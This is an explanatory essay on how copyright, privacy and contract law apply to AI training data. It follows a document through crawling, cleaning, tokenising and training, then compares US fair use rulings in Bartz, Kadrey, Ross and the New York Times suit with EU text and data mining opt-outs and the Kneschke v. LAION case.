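# Governing AI through its training data: copyright, privacy and contract law compared with rules on computing power

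## How models are trained and where the law meets their data

Training data are the text, images, code and other records that a developer uses to set the parameters of an AI model, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words. People wrote much of that material for other purposes and published it on the web, in books or in code repositories. Copyright, privacy law and contract law each give someone some control over parts of it. All three predate large language models, and none was designed to govern what an AI system can do. They still help determine what a developer may copy, keep and learn from, and so may affect what its models can do.

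### Three bodies of law

Copyright belongs to the author of a work, or to the publisher or employer who has taken over the author's rights. In the United States, only the owner may reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, or prepare derivative works such as translations and abridgements (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, 2025). The owner can enforce these rights against anyone who copies the work, including people the owner has never dealt with. Copyright is meant to let authors earn a living from their expression so that they keep producing it. It does not cover facts or ideas. The law also excuses some copying, for example under the American defence of fair use or the European and Japanese exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of works.

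Privacy law gives rights to the person a record describes, whoever wrote or owns the record. These rights protect people from misuse of information about them and give them some control over it. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy statute, places duties mainly on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It defines "personal data" as any information about an identifiable person, which includes a name on a public web page and facts about a person that copyright does not protect. "Processing" covers nearly anything done with the data, from collection and storage to deletion.

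A contract creates rights between the parties who made it. For training data, the usual contracts are a website's terms of service, a dataset's licence, a negotiated deal with a publisher, and the terms on which an AI company sells access to its model. The parties choose the terms, so a site can try to forbid automated downloading even of pages in which nobody owns copyright. Those terms don't bind someone who finds the same material elsewhere and never agreed to them.

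### One document on its way into a model

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) divides the making and use of generative AI into eight stages, because companies and users make choices with legal consequences at each one. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists the parties involved: producers, who create the material; aggregators, who collect it; processors, who clean it; model developers; vendors, who sell data; and evaluators, who test the result. Suppose a nurse publishes a post about a night shift on a blogging platform, names two colleagues and quotes half a page of a novel. The nurse and the novelist have copyright interests in the post, the nurse and the colleagues have privacy interests, and the platform has terms of service.

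Collecting the post starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows the links between them. A compliant crawler first reads robots.txt, a short file in which a site's operator asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages. The operator can address all crawlers or name particular ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) explains that some crawlers gather training data, while others feed AI search engines or fetch a page at a user's request, and that compliance with robots.txt is voluntary for all of them. The file cannot state a price or verify that a crawler identifying itself as GPTBot is genuine. Some crawlers also have several uses, so an operator who blocks one to prevent training may also drop out of search results. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that these crawlers make more than a third of classified crawler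 requests.

An opt-out is a statement by a rightsholder or another person that developers may not train on that person's material. One common form is a line in a website's robots.txt file that refuses AI crawlers. European copyright law gives force to an opt-out that a rightsholder makes "by machine-readable means". But the rightsholder may never have seen the file. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) notes that platforms and hosting companies often write such lines for thousands of sites at once, and that a site's owner often doesn't hold the rights to what appears there.

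When the crawler fetches the post, its operator makes a copy and begins to process personal data about three people. The operator may also accept or break the platform's terms, though it is unclear whether it can accept them through a program that never reads them. Many developers instead download pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. They make a new copy and begin their own processing, but because they never visited the platform, they can argue that they did not agree to its terms.

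Raw pages make poor training material, so developers remove duplicates, spam and explicit content, along with "next" buttons and like counters. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also removes batches of auto-generated and templated pages, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each transfer to another disk, change of format or filtered subset may be a further copy, and deleting the files afterwards does not undo an infringement, in the view of the U.S. Copyright Office. Cleaning sometimes removes the author's name too, which may trigger a separate American rule against removing copyright information. Under European privacy law, selecting and altering records both count as processing. Developers can also conveniently remove the two colleagues' names at this stage. When cleaning licensed text, they have to follow the licence's conditions, which for Wikipedia's text often include attribution and sharing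 on the same terms.

A tokeniser then splits the post into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and replaces each token with a number. For copyright purposes, this is another change of format. Different tokenisers split the same text differently, so their token counts are only roughly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model trained partly for Korean, gives a count of 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenisers it compares.

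Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, begins with random parameters. The model receives the opening of the nurse's post and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token the nurse wrote and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for each token of the post and for trillions of others. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which published its whole training process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), reports that a model gains most of its knowledge and general language ability at this stage.

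Pretraining involves more copying, first to fast storage and then briefly in the batches fed to the model. Whether the brief copies last long enough to infringe depends on the hardware and software. It is harder to say whether the finished parameters also contain copies. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data nearly word for word. Developers describe it as rare and unintended, and some deny that a model contains any copy of its data. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), answer that a model learns patterns at every level of abstraction, and that a sufficiently specific pattern is the memorised text. If the model can reproduce the half page of the novel, then anyone who copies the model may be copying the novel. Privacy regulators face a similar question about the colleagues' names.

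In post-training, the developer adjusts the pretrained model with smaller sets of examples, ratings or graded tasks. It may fine-tune the model on sample answers, or let the model attempt a task in a test environment, have a program score the outcome and reinforce what worked. The nurse's post will rarely appear directly in this data. Two other sources matter more: users' prompts and the outputs of other models. OpenAI may train on the prompts of ordinary ChatGPT users unless they opt out, while business customers have to opt in (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). Here the developer has a direct agreement with the people whose data it uses. Training on the outputs of other models is called distillation, and the terms on which a company sells access to its model may forbid it.

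A document left out of training can still appear in a model's answers, because many systems search the web or a database while responding to a user and add what they find to the prompt. This also involves copying, but it does not change the model's parameters.

### Sources and sizes

Web crawls supply the bulk of the human-written text in most large collections. The rest comes from books, code, scientific papers, news, licensed archives and users' own data. The training set for a recent Yandex model, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), also includes legal codes, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks. Developers often call such material "publicly available", which only means they could access it. The Pile, a widely used research dataset from 2020, included 196,640 books that its makers took from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Licensed material comes from publishers,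 picture agencies and specialist data companies, and developers value it partly because competitors may not have it.

Synthetic data, generated by models rather than people, have become a main part of what models are trained on. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens for one American developer's largest model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The Copyright Office counts rewriting among the steps that may engage an owner's right over derivative works, so rephrased text may still be subject to claims from the owners of the original pages.

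Exact figures come mostly from developers who publish their models' parameters. Hausenloy and colleagues describe growing secrecy about how frontier models are trained. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figures for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Other disclosed details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | web pages, code, mathematics, long documents | *DeepSeek-V4* |
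| K2-Horizon, 32B version | 22 trillion | about 10 trillion synthetic | *K2-Horizon* |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | drawn from a mix of 20 trillion | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | about 70% from the ready-made Nemotron datasets | *Motif 3* |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 37.5 billion tokens in post-training | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
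| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 45 billion tokens in post-training | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |

The largest of these sets would hold about 25 trillion words if it were all English prose. Post-training for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used less than one per cent as many tokens as pretraining. The Motif 3 figure shows how much a developer can rely on material that others collected and cleaned, several steps removed from the people who wrote it.

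### Quantity, content and conditions

A rule about data can affect a model's abilities by reducing the quantity of data. Developers have generally obtained better models by increasing data, parameters and training compute (the arithmetic done in training) together, so a large enough shortage of data could hold them back. Some people who want to use lawsuits to slow AI hope for this effect. However, training collections can be very large. At 100,000 words each, the Pile's 196,640 unauthorised books would make up roughly a tenth of one per cent of a 22-trillion-token collection.

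Token counts are a poor guide to usefulness, though, because a rule can also change the content of the data. Developers value books, encyclopedias and academic papers because they are edited and dense with facts, and a model for medical work benefits from medical papers. Losing a small amount of specialised text might therefore weaken a particular skill while barely changing the token count. Hausenloy and colleagues propose doing this deliberately, by requiring developers to filter out material that would teach dangerous abilities. Opt-outs change the content unintentionally, because large, professionally managed sites refuse AI crawlers more often than other sites do.

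Other rules leave the data in the training set but set conditions on their use or make that use more visible to outsiders. A publisher may demand a fee, and a statute may require developers to disclose their sources or answer requests from people described in the data. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that developers above some threshold show their datasets to an outside evaluator, and that data vendors verify their customers' identities. A developer that complies might train exactly the same model as before, but such rules change the cost of training, who can afford it, and how much outsiders know about the data used.

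A single rule can work in more than one of these ways. If a news publisher wins the right to refuse training, some developers will drop its archive and lose some text and perhaps some knowledge of current events. Others will keep both by paying for a licence and accepting its terms. The strength of a legal claim does not depend on what the text would teach a model. A publisher may have a strong copyright claim over a collection of recent poems, while nobody may have a claim over a freely licensed paper on how a virus spreads.

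## American copyright law: fair use and how copies are obtained

Congress has not written a copyright exception for AI training, so American developers that copy protected works without permission rely on fair use, a general defence that excuses some copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges apply it case by case. The number of cases is growing quickly. More than 30 AI copyright suits were ongoing in February 2025 (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). By June 2026 the total filed had passed 100, according to Kupferschmid (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*. Most of these suits have not yet produced a ruling on fair use.

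### The four factors

To decide whether a use is fair under the Copyright Act, a judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; the amount of the work used; and the likely effect on the potential market for the work (Maynard, Reichman and colleagues, 2025). No formula combines these factors, and the party that did the copying has to prove that its use was fair.

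When judges consider the purpose of a use, they look for one that is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new and serves a different end from the original. AI developers cite a 2015 decision in which the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of library books without permission. Google used the scans to build a search index that displayed short snippets, and the court found that the index gave people information about books without replacing them. Rightsholders cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photographer's picture. Warhol's foundation had licensed one of the portraits to a magazine, and magazines also licensed the photographer's own work. The Court held that new artistic meaning did not make up for that shared commercial purpose.

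Under the other factors, novels and poems get more protection than factual works. Training uses whole works, which normally counts against the copier, but judges also consider how much of the text reaches the public. To assess market effect, judges consider the harm that would follow if everyone copied as the defendant did, including lost sales and, in some circumstances, lost licence fees.

### Bought books and pirated books

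Three authors, among them the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in San Francisco. Anthropic had built a permanent digital library of books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, including the books that also went into the Pile. Later it bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company then selected parts of this library to train particular models and kept the rest.

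In his ruling of 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup treated these as separate uses, each needing its own defence. He found training fair and highly transformative because the model drew patterns from the books to produce new text. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Anthropic ran filters to prevent this. Alsup said a case about infringing outputs would be different. He also found it fair to scan the purchased books, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and destroyed, and Anthropic did not pass the scans to anyone else.

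Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. In his view, buying a book later did not undo the original infringement, and planning to train on some of the copies did not excuse acquiring all of them. He also doubted that any developer could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy.

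The authors argued that training harmed their market because models would generate competing books and because authors would lose the fees that developers might have paid for permission to train. Judge Alsup compared the first complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. He also held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to a market in training licences. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court will review the order.

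### Market dilution

Two days later, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, also ruled for the developer, in this case Meta, but disagreed with much of this reasoning. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued the company over its Llama models. Meta, too, had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but gave most weight to the market factor, and considered three kinds of harm.

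The evidence did not support the argument that the model might reproduce the books. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' works. Judge Chhabria rejected the alternative argument, that the authors had lost licence fees for training, as circular, for reasons discussed below.

Another theory, market dilution, is that a model trained on books can help people produce so many competing books that the originals lose sales, even if none of the new books copies them. Judge Chhabria thought this theory would often succeed. The judge expected dilution to matter little for famous authors, whose readers want their books in particular, and more for ordinary romance or spy novels and for writers who have yet to find an audience. But these authors had barely argued the theory and offered no real evidence, while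 Meta had submitted an analysis in which an expert found no effect on their sales, so Meta won. The judge stressed that the decision covered only these thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, and also thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The judges also disagreed about how to treat piracy. Judge Alsup treated a pirated library as a separate infringement, while Judge Chhabria considered the download together with the training it was for. Downloading from pirate sites could still count against Meta, for instance if it had helped support those sites, but the authors had not shown that it did. A separate claim, that Meta had uploaded pieces of the books to other users while downloading them, remained undecided.

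The U.S. Copyright Office had already endorsed the market dilution theory in its May 2025 report on training, released in a pre-publication version. The Office acknowledged that the theory was new territory but found that the statute's wording covered it, though courts are free to disregard the report. It placed uses of training data along a range, from noncommercial research whose outputs contain none of the original works, which is likely to be fair, to copying from pirate sources to generate competing material when licences are reasonably available, which is unlikely to be. It thought that a developer's knowing use of pirated material should weigh against fair use without deciding the matter, and that filters which stop a model from reproducing its sources should weigh in favour. It advised the government to let licensing develop without intervening.

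The main objection to market dilution is that copyright has traditionally protected authors from copies of their work, not from competition. Nobody owns the spy novel as a genre, and a human who reads a hundred of them may write another. Causation is also a problem, because Llama could presumably have written spy novels just as well if Meta had left out these thirteen authors' books. The usual answer is that judges have to consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. If every developer could copy every novel, the combined effect might be large even though no single book makes a difference. That answer follows from established law, but an author must still prove that a particular market has suffered or is likely to.

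### The Ross case in the trial court

Only one American appeals court has ruled on fair use in AI training, in a dispute over a much simpler system. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, combines court opinions, which nobody owns, with material added by its editors, including headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions.

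Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained its program. Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant as answers. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained the program on them to recognise which passages answer which questions. A customer who typed in a question received passages from a bank of about ten million court opinions and never saw a headnote.

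In its petition to appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) played down how much it had used, putting the figure at 0.076 per cent of the more than 28 million headnotes on Westlaw, or roughly 21,000. The ruling covered fewer headnotes. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 where the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed considerably from the underlying court opinion. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts one by one and found that for 2,243 of the headnotes no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He did this without an expert, explaining in a passage quoted by the law firm FKKS, "I am myself an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes."

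Judge Bibas first planned to leave fair use to a jury. In 2023 the judge thought that Ross might have created "a brand-new research platform" with a different purpose from Westlaw's, and wondered whether Thomson Reuters would ever use or sell its headnotes as training data. In February 2025, according to extracts in Sookman (2025), the judge instead found that Ross meant to compete with Westlaw and that one further market was "obvious: data to train legal AIs". Ross had argued that it transformed the headnotes into numbers representing relationships among legal words. It also relied on older cases that allowed a company to copy software as an intermediate step towards its own product. Judge Bibas answered that those cases concerned computer code, which a competitor had to copy to reach the unprotected functions inside it, whereas Ross did not need to copy the headnotes. Skadden's *Court Reverses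 Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that the judge concluded Ross could have developed its own legal search product without infringing.

Ross won on two factors because the headnotes were "not that creative" and its customers never received them, as the law firm Finnegan notes. Those factors were not enough to establish fair use. The 2025 rulings by the three trial judges compare as follows.

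| Factor | *Bartz*, training only | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | favoured Anthropic | favoured Meta | favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | favoured the authors | favoured the authors | favoured Ross |
| Amount used | favoured Anthropic | favoured Meta | favoured Ross |
| Effect on the market | favoured Anthropic | favoured Meta, on the evidence | favoured Thomson Reuters |
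| Result | fair use | fair use | not fair use |

In all three cases, the side that won on purpose and market effect won overall.

### The Ross case on appeal

The judge allowed Ross to appeal before the rest of the case went to trial. By then the company was defunct. It had closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

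At the hearing on 11 June 2026, much of the argument concerned how Ross had obtained the headnotes. Thomson Reuters, which had refused Ross a licence, argued that Ross acted in bad faith by getting the content through LegalEase instead, as the law firm Stevens & Lee reports in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. Ross replied that bad faith is irrelevant to fair use. According to another law firm, Sterne Kessler, Ross cited Supreme Court authority that a person whose request for permission fails may still make fair use of a work.

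The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a panel of three, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright because editors had to choose which legal point to cover, which facts to include and how to word them. It also held that Ross's use was not fair.

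Ross's best argument on transformation was that it had only trained on the headnotes and never shown them to anyone. The panel accepted that this was arguably a slight difference in use. But Ross trained its program to serve a legal research platform, and Westlaw also used the headnotes for legal research. The panel therefore found the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial...* (2026). So a developer does not establish a new purpose merely by showing that it copied for training, because a court may also consider what the trained product is for.

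Ross's own conduct made it easier for Thomson Reuters to show market harm. Ross's executives hoped to replace Westlaw, it advertised direct comparisons, and some law firms switched. The panel also counted harm to a market for training data. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, the panel described the licensing of headnotes for AI training as a "rapidly developing" market. Thomson Reuters did not need to have sold headnotes to another AI company, since it was already training its own AI search tool on them. Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That conclusion is too broad, because the panel was judging a direct competitor with a highly similar purpose and did not decide how a lost licensing market would weigh against a strongly transformative use.

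The opinion also distinguishes the case from disputes over generative AI, because Ross's program created no new expression and could only return passages from existing court opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

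Both sides in those cases can use it. The law firm Klehr expected AI developers to argue that they copied to create a new technology, not to compete with the works' owners. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains chemistry and writes software is harder to describe as a substitute for any one book than Ross's search engine was for Westlaw. Rightsholders can answer that Ross lost even though its answers contained no protected text, while a language model can write articles and stories that compete with those it learned from. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, takes the rightsholders' side.

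Others think the court went wrong before it reached fair use. Under the doctrine of merger, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the expression, because that would amount to protecting the idea. Merger could plausibly apply to a headnote that states a point of law accurately in language close to the court's own. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group of authors who favour broad access to knowledge, argues that the panel got merger wrong. The issue also matters outside law, because publishers sell edited summaries of public statistics, patents and scientific findings.

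The decision binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The large generative AI cases are mostly in California and New York, under other appeals courts. Delaware still matters because many American technology companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated there, and a rightsholder can generally sue a company where it is incorporated. The company may ask for a transfer, but the ruling gives rightsholders a reason to sue there.

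### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

A federal court in Manhattan is considering claims over far more material than the 2,243 headnotes. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the court has since joined its case with suits by other publishers and by authors. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and, as of 2 November 2026, were awaiting a decision on summary judgment, a ruling without trial.

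Microsoft argues that using books and news articles to train the model behind its Copilot assistant is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The news publishers responded with a brief on 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The publishers object both to training and to systems that look up articles while answering a user, and they deny that putting an article on the open web gives developers an implied licence to copy it.

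These claims are difficult to make for news, because much of its value lies in facts, which copyright doesn't protect. In Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, experts say publishers have to show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for journalism written by people. Dilution may be easier to prove for news than it was for the authors suing Meta, because a reader who gets the day's news from a chatbot has less need for a newspaper. But if readers leave because the chatbot gives them the facts, publishers will have to explain why copyright should protect them from that loss.

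The United States government has sided with the developers, telling the judge that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability for infringement, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. This puts the Justice Department at odds with much of the report by the Copyright Office, also a federal body. OpenAI cites 20 briefs from outside supporters, including the government's, and several of them dispute the market dilution theory. The judge does not have to follow any of these briefs. Government support has not always helped developers. Ross cited a Justice Department statement on AI to the Third Circuit but lost. Thomson Reuters had replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

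### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about whether a lost training fee counts as harm. Anyone who makes fair use of a work avoids paying for it, so if every unpaid fee counted, the market factor would always weigh against the user. Courts therefore count fees only in markets that already exist or that owners would normally develop. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count training licences. Judge Bibas, the Third Circuit and the Copyright Office were willing to count them where a market exists or is likely. Each licence developers buy could therefore count against them, because it helps to show that a market exists. If courts instead hold that training needs no licence, developers have less reason to buy one, and the market may never grow.

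Developers also argue that a model mostly learns what copyright does not protect, such as facts, grammar and genre conventions, and that nobody could negotiate with the owners of trillions of words. The second argument is strong for web text, whose authors are often anonymous or impossible to trace, but weaker for books, music and news, where a limited number of publishers hold large catalogues. Rightsholders reply that developers want the expression as well as the facts, because a model learns to write well from good writing. They also argue that an industry that pays for chips, electricity and engineers should pay for its texts too.

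Some supporters of fair use appeal to national security. In March 2026, Ross told the Third Circuit that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. Ross cited Anthropic's court filings in a dispute with the Defense Department as evidence that the government "heavily relies on AI models" and that such models need training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had made a broader version of the argument to the White House, warning that the United States would lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use data freely and American ones could not.

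If access to protected works makes models more capable, and the country with the best models gains a military advantage, then a rule that withholds those works weakens the country's defense, a harm that no individual author bears. Judges may consider public benefits when they weigh fair use. But this argument shows only that developers need access, not that they need it for free. Judge Chhabria rejected the suggestion that rulings against developers would halt the technology, because companies that expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay. Federal law also provides that when a contractor copies a work for the government and with its consent, the owner can claim compensation from the government but cannot stop the copying. This would protect a model built for the armed forces, but not a commercial model that they later buy.

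The security argument is most convincing when payment can't get a license, because the owner refuses to grant one at any price or can't be traced. The argument was a poor fit for Ross, whose product was a legal search engine.

### One book by three routes

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a university textbook about viruses. The developer could buy a printed copy and scan it, pay the publisher for a licence, or download the book from a pirate site.

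| Route | Keeping a digital copy | Training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bought and scanned | fair, on Judge Alsup's reasoning, if the scan replaces the paper copy and stays inside the company | fair for Judge Alsup; for Judge Chhabria, it depends on harm to the market |
| Licensed | lawful within the terms of the licence | lawful if the licence covers training |
| Downloaded from a pirate site | infringing for Judge Alsup | fair in itself for Judge Alsup; Judge Chhabria would consider the download and the training together |

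Buying a book does not normally give the buyer a right to copy it, so the developer that scans the textbook still depends on fair use. Its position would be weaker, and more like Ross's, if it built a study assistant for medical students and the publisher sold one too, or if the publisher already licensed its textbooks for training. The licensed copy is the safest because the developer does not need a fair use defence.

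However a developer obtains its copies, the same words enter the training run and the model learns the same things about viruses. Judge Alsup's ruling changed what Anthropic owed for its library, but a developer that follows it can train on the same titles for the price of second-hand copies and the labour of scanning them. This is a serious weakness in copyright law for anyone who wants to use it to limit what models can do. The law may still make training more expensive, and it may stop a developer from using works that nobody will sell. How much either effect would slow progress depends on how much models need those works.

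Rules on acquisition can be stricter where the owner controls access. A separate American statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical barriers such as encryption or a paywall. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers relied on it when they sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, alleging that the company had circumvented the protections on their sites. Because such a claim concerns how a company gained access, it might succeed even if the training that followed was fair use. Someone who has published a page openly, without such barriers, cannot use this claim.

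The rulings also do not become stricter as systems become more capable. Ross lost even though its search engine could not generate text, while Anthropic and Meta, which were training some of the most capable models of their time, both won on whether training was fair use. Generality can even help a developer under the purpose factor, because a system with thousands of uses is harder to portray as a substitute for a particular work.

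Market dilution comes closest to a test of capability, since a model that writes better novels can do more harm to novelists. But it covers only the ability to produce works that compete with the originals. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus would not reduce sales of the textbook it learned from. The filters that helped Anthropic in court were similarly narrow. They stopped Claude from reproducing passages of books, but not from using what it had learned from them.

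## Copyright opt-outs and national borders

In Europe, statutes settle much of what American judges are still deciding case by case. The copying involved in training is illegal in the EU unless a specific exception allows it (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, one of which covers commercial developers but lets rightsholders opt out.

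### Who may mine and who may refuse

The directive defines mining as any automated technique that analyses digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries, museums and archives copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders cannot opt out of this exception, and contract terms that exclude it have no effect. The institutions may also keep their copies, for instance so that others can check their results.

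Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, and applies to mining for any purpose. The developer must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have expressly reserved the right to mine it. Rightsholders can reserve this right without registering, paying a fee or giving a reason. For works on the open web, the reservation should take an appropriate form, "such as machine-readable means". For other works, a contract or a public declaration can be enough. If the reservation is valid, the exception no longer applies and the developer needs a licence. This gives rightsholders a stronger position than authors have in the United States, where a developer can still claim fair use after the author has objected.

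The directive does not say what happens to copies that a developer made before the reservation. A reservation is usually read as applying only to later copying, so copying that was lawful at the time stays lawful. The developer may keep those copies only for as long as the mining requires. Making a new copy for a later training run probably has to meet both conditions again. Article 4 does not require a developer to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on the work. This favours established developers, who crawled much of the web before many sites opted out.

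### What a machine can read

In the leading case on opt-outs, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes free datasets pairing links to images with text descriptions, over a single photograph. LAION had downloaded it from a stock agency's website to compare the image with its description. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the agency's terms of service banned "automated programs" from downloading its pictures, and Kneschke argued that this ban was a valid opt-out.

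The photographer lost in the Regional Court of Hamburg in September 2024 and again on appeal on 10 December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). The appeal court held that LAION could rely on the research exception, which allows no opt-out. It also found that LAION met the conditions of the general exception because the agency's ban was not machine-readable (Freshfields, *AI training copyright part 2*). The case is now pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice (case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*).

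The lower Hamburg court had suggested, without deciding the point, that a ban written in ordinary language might count as an opt-out because AI systems can now understand it. The appeal court instead looked at the technology available in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, and was not satisfied that software of that time could have recognised and acted on such a ban. On that reasoning, the same words could be a valid opt-out for a download made a few years later.

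Other European courts have disagreed too, in cases that did not involve AI training. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a Dutch court ruled in 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, while a Danish court ruled in 2025 that a ban in a policy on a public web page could be enough. The Danish approach treats anything a browser can open as machine-readable. This is easier for small publishers, but a developer that crawls millions of sites would have to interpret each site's differently worded policy.

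Robots.txt avoids that problem but applies to a location, not to a work. A novelist can use it to refuse crawlers on a personal site, but it doesn't cover a copy that a fan has posted elsewhere. Some rightsholders therefore want to put the refusal in the file itself, as metadata. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry group, objects in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that people can alter such metadata, that platforms routinely remove it and that it doesn't reliably show who owns a work. The criticisms of robots.txt and of metadata are both fair, but the industry also has an interest in limiting the number of signals it must obey.

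The European Commission is trying to get agreement on a list of acceptable opt-out protocols. It planned two workshops in 2026 but postponed the second after participants disagreed at the first in June, according to the Disruptive Competition Project. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission by Creative Commons, says that there is still no agreed standard and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a European registry of opt-outs.

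On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared signal in robots.txt that lets a site refuse AI training by all crawlers at once. Until then, an operator had to name each crawler and keep the list up to date. Alissa Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the signal has no official status at the body that sets internet standards, but that adoption by these four companies by 2027 could make it the standard in practice. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary, but the signal could still have legal consequences in Europe, because a developer would struggle to argue that its crawler could not read a signal that its largest competitors follow.

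### Whether the exception covers generative AI

Some rightsholders argue that lawmakers in 2019 were thinking of researchers looking for patterns in medical papers, not companies building systems that write articles. They also cite a rule in international copyright treaties that exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Developers answer that the definition of mining is broad, and that the Union's AI Act of 2024 expressly applies the Article 4 opt-out to developers of general-purpose models, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training.

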